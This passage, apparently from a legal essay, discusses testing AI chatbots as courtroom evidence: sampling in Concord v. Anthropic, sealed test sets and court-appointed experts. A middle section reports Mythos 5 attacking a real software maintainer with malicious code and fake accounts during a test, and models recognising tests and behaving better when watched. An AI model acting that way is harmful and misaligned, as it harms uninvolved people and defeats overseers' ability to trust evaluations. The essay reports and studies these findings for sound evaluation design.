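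The suggestion also addresses the prisoner's dilemma that Bavli describes. The court holds both experts to one method, so each can give up searching for a favourable specification without having to trust the other to do the same. Each side may still have searched in private beforehand. A retailer that knows vague questions hurt its case will argue against them, but it has to give a reason the judge can check. It might claim that shoppers rarely ask such questions, which may prove false when checked against the logs.

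The parties need to agree in advance on scoring as well as sampling. In *Concord*, van Keulen fixed the size of a common sample in May 2025, but in December the parties were still disputing how to classify lyrics that Claude had partly invented. By then each side could probably guess which classification would help it.

If the court makes both experts use the same method and chooses a bad one, both will report the same wrong answer and nobody will contradict it. The judge could reduce this risk by letting each side add one alternative analysis, provided that its expert names the analysis before seeing the data and labels it as an addition.

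### The sampling dispute in Concord v. Anthropic

The common sample in *Concord* came out of a dispute about Claude's ordinary use. The publishers wanted the Claude records that concerned song lyrics, from a dataset of hundreds of millions of records covering September 2023 to March 2024. Both sides accepted that Claude's typical uses could be relevant, but searching the whole dataset was technically impractical.

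In March 2025, van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample and told the parties to agree on its size and contents. The sample had to include records from before and after the lawsuit began, and keep each prompt with its output. If the parties could not agree, they were to file a joint statement of their disputes, with at most one ten-page expert declaration from each side. She also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the full six months, so the company could not help design a sample and then reject it if the results were unfavourable.

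Concord Music Group and Anthropic disagreed about how many records to sample. In their *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers asked for 24.5 million and Anthropic offered 1 million. Anthropic's expert was Olivia Chen, one of its own data scientists. In *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025), she pointed out that statisticians use "statistically significant" to describe a test result, not a sample. She took the court's use of the term to mean a representative sample, large enough to estimate how often users asked for lyrics.

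Both sides used the same formula. Let p be the true share of records in which a user asks for lyrics, and n the number of records in a random sample. The share in the sample will differ from p by chance, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples it will lie within 1.96 standard errors of p. Dividing that distance by p gives the relative margin of error, which expresses the uncertainty as a fraction of the rate itself:

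1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) ÷ p = 1.96 × √((1 − p)/(pn))

Anthropic proposed a relative margin of 25%. If the formula equals 0.25 and n is 1 million, p is about 0.00006, or 6 lyric requests in every 100,000 records. Chen assumed the same rate, 0.006%, and calculated a sample of 1,024,365. The publishers accepted the rate for the sake of argument but wanted a margin of 5%.

When p is this small, the formula is close to 1.96 ÷ √(pn), where pn is the expected number of lyric requests in the sample. The precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many lyric requests the sample contains. To cut the margin to a fifth, the parties need about 25 times as many records.

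| Sample | Expected lyric requests | Relative margin | Likely range of the estimate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Anthropic) | 60 | 25% | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| 5 million (court) | 300 | 11% | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| 24.5 million (publishers) | 1,470 | 5% | 5.7 to 6.3 |

Anthropic argued that the extra precision was not worth the work. It also accused the publishers of inconsistency for alleging that countless users asked Claude for lyrics and then treating such requests as extremely rare. The publishers replied that the records were relevant to many issues, some much rarer than others, and that no single assumed rate would suit them all.

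The publishers had a point, because the margin in the table applies only to the rate of lyric requests. The case also concerned how often Claude's guardrails failed when users asked for lyrics. Suppose the half of the 5-million sample from after the lawsuit began contains 150 lyric requests, and the guardrails failed in 15. The estimated failure rate is 10%, but the relative margin is 48%, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%.

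Van Keulen questioned both experts at a hearing in May. The publishers' expert accepted margins from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted 10% to 50%, so their ranges overlapped from 10% to 25%. Van Keulen's order that month for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the margin at about 11.3%, which gave 5 million records. A citation had also damaged the credibility of Chen's declaration, because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format it and Claude had given the article a made-up title and authors. Van Keulen struck the paragraph containing the citation, which defended the 25% margin, and said that the error had contributed to her conclusion.

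Five million is five times Anthropic's figure and about a fifth of the publishers'. That may be a coincidence, but a party that expects the judge to choose a number between the two proposals has reason to propose an extreme one. A judge could discourage this by announcing that she will adopt one side's proposal unchanged, as arbitrators do in baseball salary disputes. Asking each expert for a range, as van Keulen did, is a less drastic way to find out how far the two sides really disagree.

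### The publishers' own prompts among the records

The publishers' investigators had tested Claude by prompting it, so Anthropic's logs contained their conversations along with other users'. A random sample of those logs could include the investigators' conversations. A separate set of about 15,000 records was more likely to include them, because Anthropic had compiled it by searching for the songs in the lawsuit.

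The design of the sample probably increased their number. Van Keulen ordered 2.5 million records from the 27 days up to the filing of the lawsuit and 2.5 million from the following 156 days. If Claude had produced the same number of records every day, a record from the first period would have been nearly six times as likely to enter the sample as one from the second. The publishers had investigated Claude before the filing to prepare their lawsuit. Chen had warned that records from the days around the filing might include testing by the publishers or their agents. She was objecting to the publishers' plan to take records from fixed days before and after the complaint. Anthropic wanted a random draw across all six months.

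The equal split makes it easier to compare the two periods, but anyone who wants a rate for the whole six months has to weight each period by its share of all records. Suppose users asked for lyrics 10 times per 100,000 records in the first period and 5 times in the second. The rate in the combined sample would be 7.5, but if only a tenth of all records came from the first period, the true average would be 5.5.

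Lyric requests are so rare that a few test prompts can distort the rate. If the investigators wrote 60 of the 300 requests in the sample, ordinary users made only 240, and the rate for ordinary users falls from 6 to 4.8 per 100,000. The guardrails' failure rate could also shift in either direction, depending on how the investigators worded their prompts.

Van Keulen ordered the publishers to count their own prompts in the 5-million sample in October 2025, and in November she extended the order to the 15,000 records. eDiscovery Today quotes her reasoning from December that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". The publishers had opposed the November order, arguing that in such a small set the counts might help Anthropic work out which prompts were theirs. They also said that they would use the 15,000 records only to prove what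 other users had done, but that use makes it more important to separate the investigators' prompts from those of other users.

Future litigants could avoid the problem by testing only through accounts that they list in advance, so that someone can remove those accounts' records before drawing the sample. The operator should not see the list during testing, because it could then treat those accounts differently. The court or a neutral third party could hold the list until the sample is drawn.

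### The privacy of user records

Most of the sampled conversations belonged to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The publishers asked for usernames and email addresses, partly to tell investigators, Anthropic's employees and ordinary users apart. In her March order, van Keulen found that users had a privacy interest even though Anthropic had told them it might disclose some data. Anthropic had to identify its own employees and agents, and any accounts it knew belonged to the publishers. It could replace everyone else's details with codes, as long as it linked each code to that user's prompts and kept a key. *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that the court later refused to give the publishers the names of people who had used Claude to get lyrics.

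The codes also let an analyst see how many people sent the requests without knowing who anyone is. This matters for the statistics because 300 requests from 300 people provide much more information about ordinary use than 300 requests from one person.

Replacing usernames does not remove the names and personal details that people type into their conversations. Van Keulen thought it impractical for Anthropic to redact each record, so she let the company mark them all as confidential. In the New York case, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, OpenAI spent about two and a half months removing identifying details from 20 million ChatGPT logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over all of them. She held that OpenAI had not explained why this work and the existing confidentiality order were inadequate to protect users' privacy. OpenAI had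 cited van Keulen's use of the sampling formula to support its own proposed method, and Wang replied that van Keulen had then ordered Anthropic to produce the entire sample.

The retailer might not need to hand over any conversations. A reviewer under a confidentiality order could read a sample of the logs, sort the refund questions into types and report how common each type is. The parties would then write new questions in those proportions. This protects the shoppers' privacy, but people tend to write test questions more neatly than shoppers do, and the chatbot may give wrong answers to the misspelt or rambling questions that the test leaves out.

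### Adversarial collaboration in science

Scientists who disagree sometimes design an experiment together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. In one early case, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had obtained conflicting results on whether people are more committed to goals they help set than to goals they are assigned. They ran joint experiments with a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator, and published them in 1988. Much of the conflict came from the instructions, because Erez had assigned goals curtly while Latham had explained the reasons for them. Two experts who get different answers from a chatbot may find a similar explanation if they compare prompts.

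A larger experiment tested two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how densely a network is connected, and the theory's supporters locate that network mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part. Supporters of both theories helped plan the experiment, which the Cogitate Consortium reported in *Nature* in 2025, and registered their predictions in advance. Researchers committed to neither theory collected the data.

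The consortium showed 256 people pictures, such as faces and objects, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The consortium did not find the lasting synchronisation and found little sign of the second burst. Each theory also had some successes. Activity in some areas at the back did last as long as the picture, and areas at the front did carry some information about what people saw.

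Neither side gave up its theory. In 2023, after the first results became public, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because they thought the experiments had not tested its central claims. So even when two opponents agree on a test, outsiders may not accept that it tests what matters.

The opponents' refusal to concede matters less in court, because the judge or jury decides. The registered predictions are the more useful part of the example, because if the retailer has agreed beforehand that a difference of three points would count against it, it will find it hard to call that difference trivial at trial. But the scientists took part voluntarily, and about seven years passed between the first planning meeting and publication. A litigant may prefer no agreed test at all, so a court needs deadlines and a judge who will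 break deadlocks.

### Where agreement goes wrong

Negotiation takes time even when a judge supervises it. In *Concord*, van Keulen ordered the sample in March 2025, set its size in May and gave Anthropic until July to produce it. In August she was still ruling on how the publishers would review it. A retailer could update its chatbot several times in those months, so any order to preserve the version under test and its logs should come before the parties start to negotiate. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reports a preservation order for records in the litigation over song lyrics. It covered records chosen at random, half from each of two periods, and any others from that time that contained certain terms.

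The parties may also negotiate from unequal positions. The retailer holds the logs, and its engineers probably know which questions the chatbot handles badly. The publishers in *Concord* could afford a statistician to answer Anthropic's, but a group of shoppers might not be able to. Van Keulen kept the cost down by limiting each side to one short declaration. A court could require the retailer to give the customers' expert the same access to the logs and the same number of test conversations as its own expert gets.

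If the parties can strike too many prompts, only the easy ones may be left. Suppose the two sides propose 400 prompts and the commission instruction affects the answers to 40 of them. If the retailer has found those 40 in private tests and may strike 40, the agreed set will show no effect. If it could strike only ten, at least 30 would remain. Drawing prompts at random from real logs avoids this problem, because neither side chooses the individual prompts.

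An agreed set of prompts can also become outdated as the case develops. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence* describes a hearing in October 2026 at which the publishers' lawyer argued that lyrics written by Claude compete with those of human songwriters. He said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for such "synthetic" lyrics in six months. A random sample of whole conversations can help with a new question like this, but prompts written to test for copied lyrics cannot.

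Finally, an agreed sample may leave out the rare event that matters most. The publishers objected that 1 million records might miss such events, and gave the example of an Anthropic founder who, they said, had used Claude to look for their lyrics. But a larger random sample would have helped little. If the dataset held 400 million records, a sample of 5 million would have a 1.25% chance of including any particular one, and the publishers' 24.5 million would have about a 6% chance. A targeted search is the right way to find a known event. Similarly, if a chatbot makes a disastrous promise once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 typical prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. The parties should therefore set aside part of the test for suspected rare failures, let each side choose its own prompts for that part, and keep the results out of the overall rate.

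## Keeping test scenarios sealed until the test

If the retailer can read the agreed prompts before the test, its engineers can correct the chatbot's answers to those prompts without changing any others. Stability did something similar when it blocked Getty's prompts. A sealed test keeps the prompts from the retailer until the chatbot has answered them. The customers also have to hand over any prompts of their own before the run and can't replace one after seeing the answer.

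### From a scenario family to a sealed run

A sealed test starts with a scenario family, a set of test situations built on one pattern. The pattern depends on which conversations the parties have agreed the test should represent. For product returns, it might combine a product, a reason for returning it, the number of days since purchase and a way of asking. A neutral tester writes 600 questions to this pattern. A computer picks 200 at random as open items, which both sides can read, try out and criticise, and the other 400 stay sealed.

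The tester deposits the sealed questions with the court or with a custodian, a neutral person who keeps them under the court's order, and files their hashes on the docket. The hashes let everyone check later that nobody has changed the questions, but a plain hash may not keep a short question secret. Suppose a sealed question reads "Can I return these headphones after 45 days?" The retailer can't calculate the question from the hash, but it could use a program to write ten million likely questions, hash each one and look for a match. An ordinary computer would finish the hashing within seconds or minutes.

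To prevent this, the tester adds a salt, a long string of random characters, to each question before hashing it. The retailer then has to guess the salt as well as the question. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer making a billion billion guesses per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The custodian keeps the salts with the questions. If each question has its own salt, the custodian can reveal one question and its salt while keeping the rest sealed.

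Next, the court orders the retailer to freeze the version under test. In a single run, the tester asks the chatbot every sealed question, both with and without the commission instruction, and saves all the answers. The custodian then releases the questions and salts, and either side can recalculate the hashes and compare them with those on the docket.

The random split also lets the court check whether anyone has adjusted the chatbot to the open questions. If nobody has, its misstatement rates on the open and sealed questions should differ only by chance. Suppose the tester holds 500 conversations with each set and finds misstatements in 1% of the open ones and 6% of the sealed ones. That gap is more than four standard errors, so someone has probably corrected the chatbot's answers to the open questions.

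The retailer might instead correct the chatbot's answers to the whole family of scenarios. This would help future shoppers, but then only a frozen copy of the earlier version could show what the chatbot told past customers.

### How each look uses up the sealed set

A sealed set fully protects the court only the first time a score on it is reported. Suppose the retailer makes twenty small changes to its system prompt, none of which affects accuracy, and the custodian reports the score on the same 200 sealed questions after each change. If the true misstatement rate is 6%, a typical run contains 12 misstatements, but the best of twenty independent runs will contain about 6. The retailer could then present a 3% rate without having improved the system's accuracy or seen any of the questions.

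Machine learning researchers know this problem from working with a holdout, the data they set aside to check a model trained on the rest. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) notes that researchers usually use a holdout more than once. When they choose their next hypothesis based on the last result, they start to fit the chance features of the holdout. Adjusting for the number of tests works if the researchers listed the tests beforehand, but not if each test depends on earlier results.

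Their solution is a reusable holdout, which an analyst can query only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst calculates an average on the open data and submits it. If the holdout average is close, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing else. Otherwise, it returns a figure with random noise added, which makes it hard for the analyst to learn the quirks of particular items. The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout, provided that the two averages are far apart only a limited number of times. That limit grows at most with the square of the holdout's size.

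A custodian could follow the same rules. If the sealed result was within two percentage points of the open one, the custodian would confirm that, and otherwise would give a deliberately imprecise figure. After a fixed number of mismatches, the custodian would refuse further questions. But the strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the holdout, and a few hundred refund questions are probably too few to guarantee much.

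Another result from Dwork and colleagues is easier to use in court. A custodian who answers k yes-or-no questions can give only 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so a party relying on those answers can arrive at no more than 2ᵏ different final tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that the chosen one gives a false positive is at most 2ᵏ × 5%, which is 40% after three answers. The judge can bring this bound back to 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006.

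Chatbot questions take little effort to write, so the simplest approach may be to prepare several sealed sets at the start, file a hash of each, and open a new set for each run the court allows.

### How test questions leak

AI developers have shown how easily a test loses its value. They long compared their models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended abandoning it. OpenAI had used one model, GPT-5, to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to fifteen turns per problem. GPT-5 had the solutions, so for the clearest cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models being questioned reproduced some of the original solutions or problem descriptions word for word.

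GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and the software version that introduced it. The tests were hidden during the exam, but the software and its release notes had been public for years. A tester who copies refund questions from online complaints runs a similar risk, so the sealed questions should be new or come from private logs.

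OpenAI advises test writers to protect their files with passwords and to include canary strings, distinctive markers that developers can use to filter a text out of training data. It also wants experts to write more tests privately. But a developer may have access even to a private test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded its mathematics test FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders had no way to check. A court should therefore ask for a list of everyone who has had access, and the custodian should record each time someone opens the file.

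Trying out a question on a hosted chatbot can also leak it, because the provider receives every question. The tester should try out only the open items before the run.

### When the model recognises the test

Sealing hides the questions from people, but a model may still detect that a question belongs to a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked in several ways whether each transcript came from a test. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up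 to 0.95 when the transcripts showed models working as agents, using tools over many steps.

These figures measure what models can do when asked to look for a test, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted or whether doing so changes their behaviour. The evidence on these questions is mixed. Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the model recognised many alignment tests and "would generally behave unusually well" afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the later Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*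 (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a distinction between tests and real use in the internal workings of all six models it examined. A tester who only searches the chatbot's answers for remarks about being tested will therefore miss some cases.

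The most detailed recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access switched on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

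In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) described how they replayed the worst run on AISI's behalf, with simulated responses instead of the internet. They stopped the run just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, adding up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all sixteen, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would harm a real person. Asking the retailer's chatbot whether it favours commission products would therefore be a poor substitute for testing it.

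Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, never continued the attack in these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues read its reasoning and think part of the improvement may come from it remarking more often that it might be in an alignment test.

They then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for the three newer Claude models. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and when asked afterwards, it identified the scenario as a test of alignment in 45%. The newer models did both much more often, so the researchers could not tell whether those models behave better or are only better at spotting tests. The researchers had full access to the models' written reasoning, which a litigant may not get.

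### What recognition does to good and bad results

Suppose the chatbot misstates refund terms in 6% of ordinary conversations with the commission instruction and in 1% without it. Let r be the share of test conversations in which it recognises the test and then answers as if no commission were at stake. On average, the tester will measure

measured difference = (1 − r) × true difference

If r is 0.5, the five-point difference shrinks to 2.5 points, and the tester needs about 550 conversations in each condition, instead of 210, to detect it. If r is 0.9, the difference shrinks to half a point, and the tester needs about 7,700. In that case, a retailer that runs 210 conversations in each condition and finds no difference has very little evidence that none exists.

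If the chatbot recognises that it is being tested, a bad result loses less of its value as evidence than a good one does. If it still misstates the terms more often when commission is at stake, it has done so despite any tendency to behave well in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 said that a real maintainer was simulated, often for bad reasons, such as the maintainer's use of AI coding tools.

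This argument is limited because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may also behave badly when it detects that its actions will have no consequences. In the AISI scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its rate in real use could be lower. This explanation seems less plausible for refund questions, because it is hard to see why noticing a test would make a chatbot promise sixty days, and only when a commission is at stake. Even so, the customers shouldn't present the measured rate as the exact rate for real shoppers.

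The tester can make the model less likely to recognise the test by using real shoppers' questions, with their spelling mistakes, and sending them through the website at an ordinary pace. The tester can also measure how recognisable the test was by mixing its transcripts with real ones and asking the model to sort them, as Li and colleagues did. The real transcripts should come from the same chatbot, because Li and colleagues found that models' ratings of real transcripts depended partly on which model had written the replies. A score close to 0.5 would support a good result, while 0.9 would be a reason to discount it.

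Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. Using this method in a court-ordered test would require access to the model's internals, which the retailer may not have.

A tester outside a courtroom can decline to reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that did so because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A judge still has to decide the case, and so could reasonably expect a party relying on a model's good behaviour in a test to show that the test was hard to recognise.

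### Models that change or disappear

The order to freeze the chatbot should require the retailer to preserve the model, the system prompt, the filters, the settings, the stored refund documents and the software that combines them. For a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, Vaccaro asks researchers to record a hash of the exact file and any quantization (a way of storing the weights less precisely to save computing power). The custodian can then run a copy on a separate computer and prove that it is the right model.

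A hosted model is harder to freeze because the retailer only rents it. A preservation order against the retailer does not stop the developer from updating or retiring the model, so the customers may need a subpoena or a separate agreement with the developer. A model can also become unavailable for reasons none of them control. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that US export controls in June 2026 forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. The government lifted the controls within the month, but one of the two models came back only for a group of approved organisations.

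Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already lets judges respond when a party loses electronic information that it should have kept. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nothing can replace it, the judge may order measures to cure the harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The rule clearly covers a saved system prompt, but it is less clear whether it covers a rented model, since the retailer never possessed the model.

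The safest course is to run the sealed test early, because a model with a retirement date may be unavailable by the time of trial. Courts sometimes let a party record the testimony of a witness who may die before trial for a similar reason. The custodian can keep the model's answers sealed until the parties have settled the scoring rules.

Even a frozen hosted model usually runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer receives each sealed question as the tester sends it and could add a filter halfway through or treat the tester's account differently. Running the test quickly from several ordinary accounts makes both harder. The tester can also put the same open questions to the chatbot before and after the run, and a clear change in the error rate would suggest that someone had altered the system. If more is at stake, the court could have the developer install the frozen version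 on isolated machines that only the custodian can use. The court would still have to rely on the developer's sworn statement that it had installed the right version.

### Objecting to questions that a party has not seen

Sealing test scenarios creates a fairness problem because a party that has not seen the questions cannot point out that one is ambiguous, describes a product the shop never sold, or has the wrong answer in the scoring key. This is a serious concern because such faults can survive expert review. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published the set in 2024. When OpenAI later audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Those faults alone affect about 16% of the whole set. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement,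 but has since estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that set are broken.

The 200 open items partly answer the objection because they are a random sample of the same questions. If both sides check them all and find no faults, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than 1.5% of the questions are faulty, or at most about six of the 400 sealed ones. If they find ten faulty questions, the tester can expect about twenty in the sealed set and look for the same mistakes there.

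The court could also let each side's outside lawyers read the sealed questions before the run, on condition that they don't show them to their clients. American courts use similar restrictions to protect trade secrets. When AISI and Anthropic investigated the Mythos 5 incident, they similarly let a small number of researchers at both organisations analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive details. But the retailer's outside lawyers don't know its refund terms as well as its staff do, and may not notice that a question involves a product with a special guarantee. They would also find it hard to forget what they had read when they next advised the retailer on its chatbot.

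Full disclosure after the run, when the retailer can no longer change the answers, lets the people who know the products check every question. But each side will then object only to the questions that hurt it. The retailer, for example, will look for faults in the questions its chatbot got wrong and keep quiet about equally faulty ones it got right.

The custodian can reduce this problem by releasing the material in stages. After the run, both sides receive the questions and the scoring key but not the chatbot's answers. They have a few days to object, and the tester removes or corrects faulty items in both conditions. The custodian releases the answers only after this step. The retailer could put the questions to its own copy of the chatbot during those days to find out which ones to challenge, so the order should forbid this and require the retailer to keep its logs.

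## Appointing a neutral tester under Rule 706

A sealed test needs someone independent of both parties to write the questions, run the test and answer for the results. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint that person as an expert witness. Feldstein, Cyr and Horn (2018) reviewed the rule's use in patent cases and quote the drafters' reasons for it: parties shopped for experts, some experts could be bought, and many reputable ones avoided lawsuits.

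### The rule step by step

Either side can ask the judge to appoint an expert, and the judge can also do so without a request. The judge may begin with an order to show cause, which tells the parties to explain why the court should not appoint an expert. The retailer might answer that both sides already have good experts and that a third would only add delay. The judge has wide discretion, and an appeals court will overturn the decision only if the judge abused that discretion.

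*Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging's guide for federal judges, draws on interviews with federal judges. It reports that parties rarely suggest an appointment and that judges sometimes notice the need for one only on the eve of trial. The customers should therefore ask for an appointment at the first case-management conference.

The judge may then invite nominations, and can appoint someone both sides accept or choose someone neither side named. Agreement can be hard to reach even when the candidates differ little. In *Ai-Daiwa, Ltd. v. Apparent, Inc. et al* (2014), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California over faulty solar-power devices, all three candidates worked for the same engineering firm, but the companies still could not agree on one. The judge picked one of the two whom the manufacturer had proposed. A court can also appoint several experts,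 which may suit an AI test, since few people know both language models and statistics well. The rule requires each expert to consent to serve.

Next, the judge must instruct the expert, either in writing, with a copy filed with the court, or at a conference that the parties can attend. Cecil and Willging describe a case about a school for the blind in which the judge asked each party to propose instructions before writing the court's own. This would work well in a case about a chatbot, because the two drafts would show early whether the parties wanted to measure the same thing.

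The expert must tell the parties about any findings, which is the rule's most useful provision against selective reporting. A party's consultant can find no effect and never mention it, but a neutral tester must report that result to both sides, and either can use it at trial. Any party may depose the expert. The judge or any party may call the expert to testify, and every party may cross-examine the expert, including the party that called them.

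The judge sets a reasonable fee for the expert's work. In most civil cases the parties pay it in shares the judge decides, and the winner may later recover its share from the loser as costs. The judge also decides whether to tell the jury who appointed the expert. Feldstein and colleagues quote the judge in one patent trial, who told jurors not to give the neutral professor's opinion greater weight simply because the court had ordered his involvement.

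Finally, the rule does not stop the parties from calling their own experts. The customers and the retailer could each still search for a favourable specification and present its result beside the neutral one. The neutral result would make theirs less persuasive, since each side would have to explain why its figure differed from one that nobody had chosen to favour a side. A judge who wants to restrict the parties' own tests has to use other powers, such as those in Rule 16 of the civil rules.

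### Witnesses, technical advisors and special masters

A judge can also get help from a technical advisor, who explains difficult material in private and gives no evidence. The leading case, *Reilly v. United States*, concerned a baby who suffered severe brain damage during her birth at a naval hospital. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, held two short meetings with an economist, Arthur Mead, for help in calculating damages. The government had learned of the judge's search by chance, when one of its lawyers telephoned another economist the judge had approached.

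After the judge awarded the family about $11 million, the government argued that he should have followed Rule 706 when he appointed an advisor. Writing for the appeals court in *Reilly v. U.S.*, Selya (1988) disagreed, because the rule covers "expert witnesses" and judges appoint advisors under their inherent authority. Few safeguards therefore apply to advisors. K&L Gates' *Behind the Curtain* (2016) points out that Rule 706 allows the parties to depose and cross-examine an expert witness, but no rule governs an advisor. According to Cecil and Willging, the *Reilly* court expected such appointments to be "hen's teeth rare". The court recommended that the judge put the advisor's job description on the record and obtain a sworn statement at the end that the advisor had kept to it.

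A special master is closer to a deputy judge than to an expert witness. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a master can hold hearings and decide or recommend how to resolve disputes, subject to the judge's review. Judges can use masters for pre-trial work that no available judge could handle effectively and in time.

| Role | Run the test? | Advise on the plan? | Hold sealed scenarios? |
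|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 706 witness | Yes, because both sides can question the results | Yes, if the order includes it | Possible, but a separate custodian is safer |
| Technical advisor | No, because the results would be evidence | Yes, by explaining the parties' objections to the judge | Possible, but no rule regulates the work |
| Special master | Poorly suited, because the master might have to rule on the test | Yes, by hearing objections and proposing a ruling | Yes, along with disputes over access |

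The technical advisor is the riskiest choice for anything beyond explanation. Suppose the judge's advisor tries twenty refund questions on the chatbot and privately tells the judge that it seemed accurate. The judge then has a result that neither party knows about, from a test with no written specification.

One trial court allowed the same person to serve as both special master and expert witness. Combining the roles would save money in a sealed test, but a master who had written the questions would be a poor judge of complaints that they were ambiguous. In a small case, the court clerk could hold the sealed file instead of a master.

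### Altai, Renaud and Kaidi

*Computer Associates v. Altai* shows how much influence an appointed expert can have. A programmer left Computer Associates for its competitor Altai, took source code with him and used it to write about 30% of a component in Altai's software. When Computer Associates sued, Altai had other programmers rewrite the component without access to the copied version. The main question was whether the new version still infringed copyright, which protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Judge Pratt, who tried the case without a jury, expected extensive technical evidence from both sides, so he appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (*Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc.*, 1991).

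Besides explaining the code, Davis pointed out weaknesses in an earlier court's approach, which treated a program's overall purpose as its one idea and most of the rest as expression. He suggested another approach that fitted computer science better, and Pratt adopted it. Pratt compared the programs at several levels, from the code up to the general outline, and found that the rewritten version did not infringe. Computer Associates complained on appeal that Pratt had relied too heavily on Davis's opinions. The appeals court approved of the arrangement because Pratt had made the final decision himself, and it used his analysis as a guide for its own test of software copying.

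A chatbot tester could easily end up in the same role. To count misstatements, the tester must decide whether a reply that gives the right number of days but omits a restocking fee is false, and that may be a legal question about what misleads a consumer. Davis helped a judge, who could question his reasoning and give reasons for accepting it in a written opinion, but a jury gives no such reasons. The judge in a jury case should therefore settle the legal meaning of "misleading" before the tester writes the scoring rule.

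In *Renaud v. Martin Marietta*, the judge asked for much less. Residents of a Denver suburb blamed cancers and other illnesses on hydrazines, toxic chemicals from a missile plant, in their drinking water. They had no measurements from their own taps. Their experts used a single 1985 sample from a waste pond at the plant to estimate the plant's releases over 11 years. The suburb had stopped getting water from the treatment works near the plant two years before that sample.

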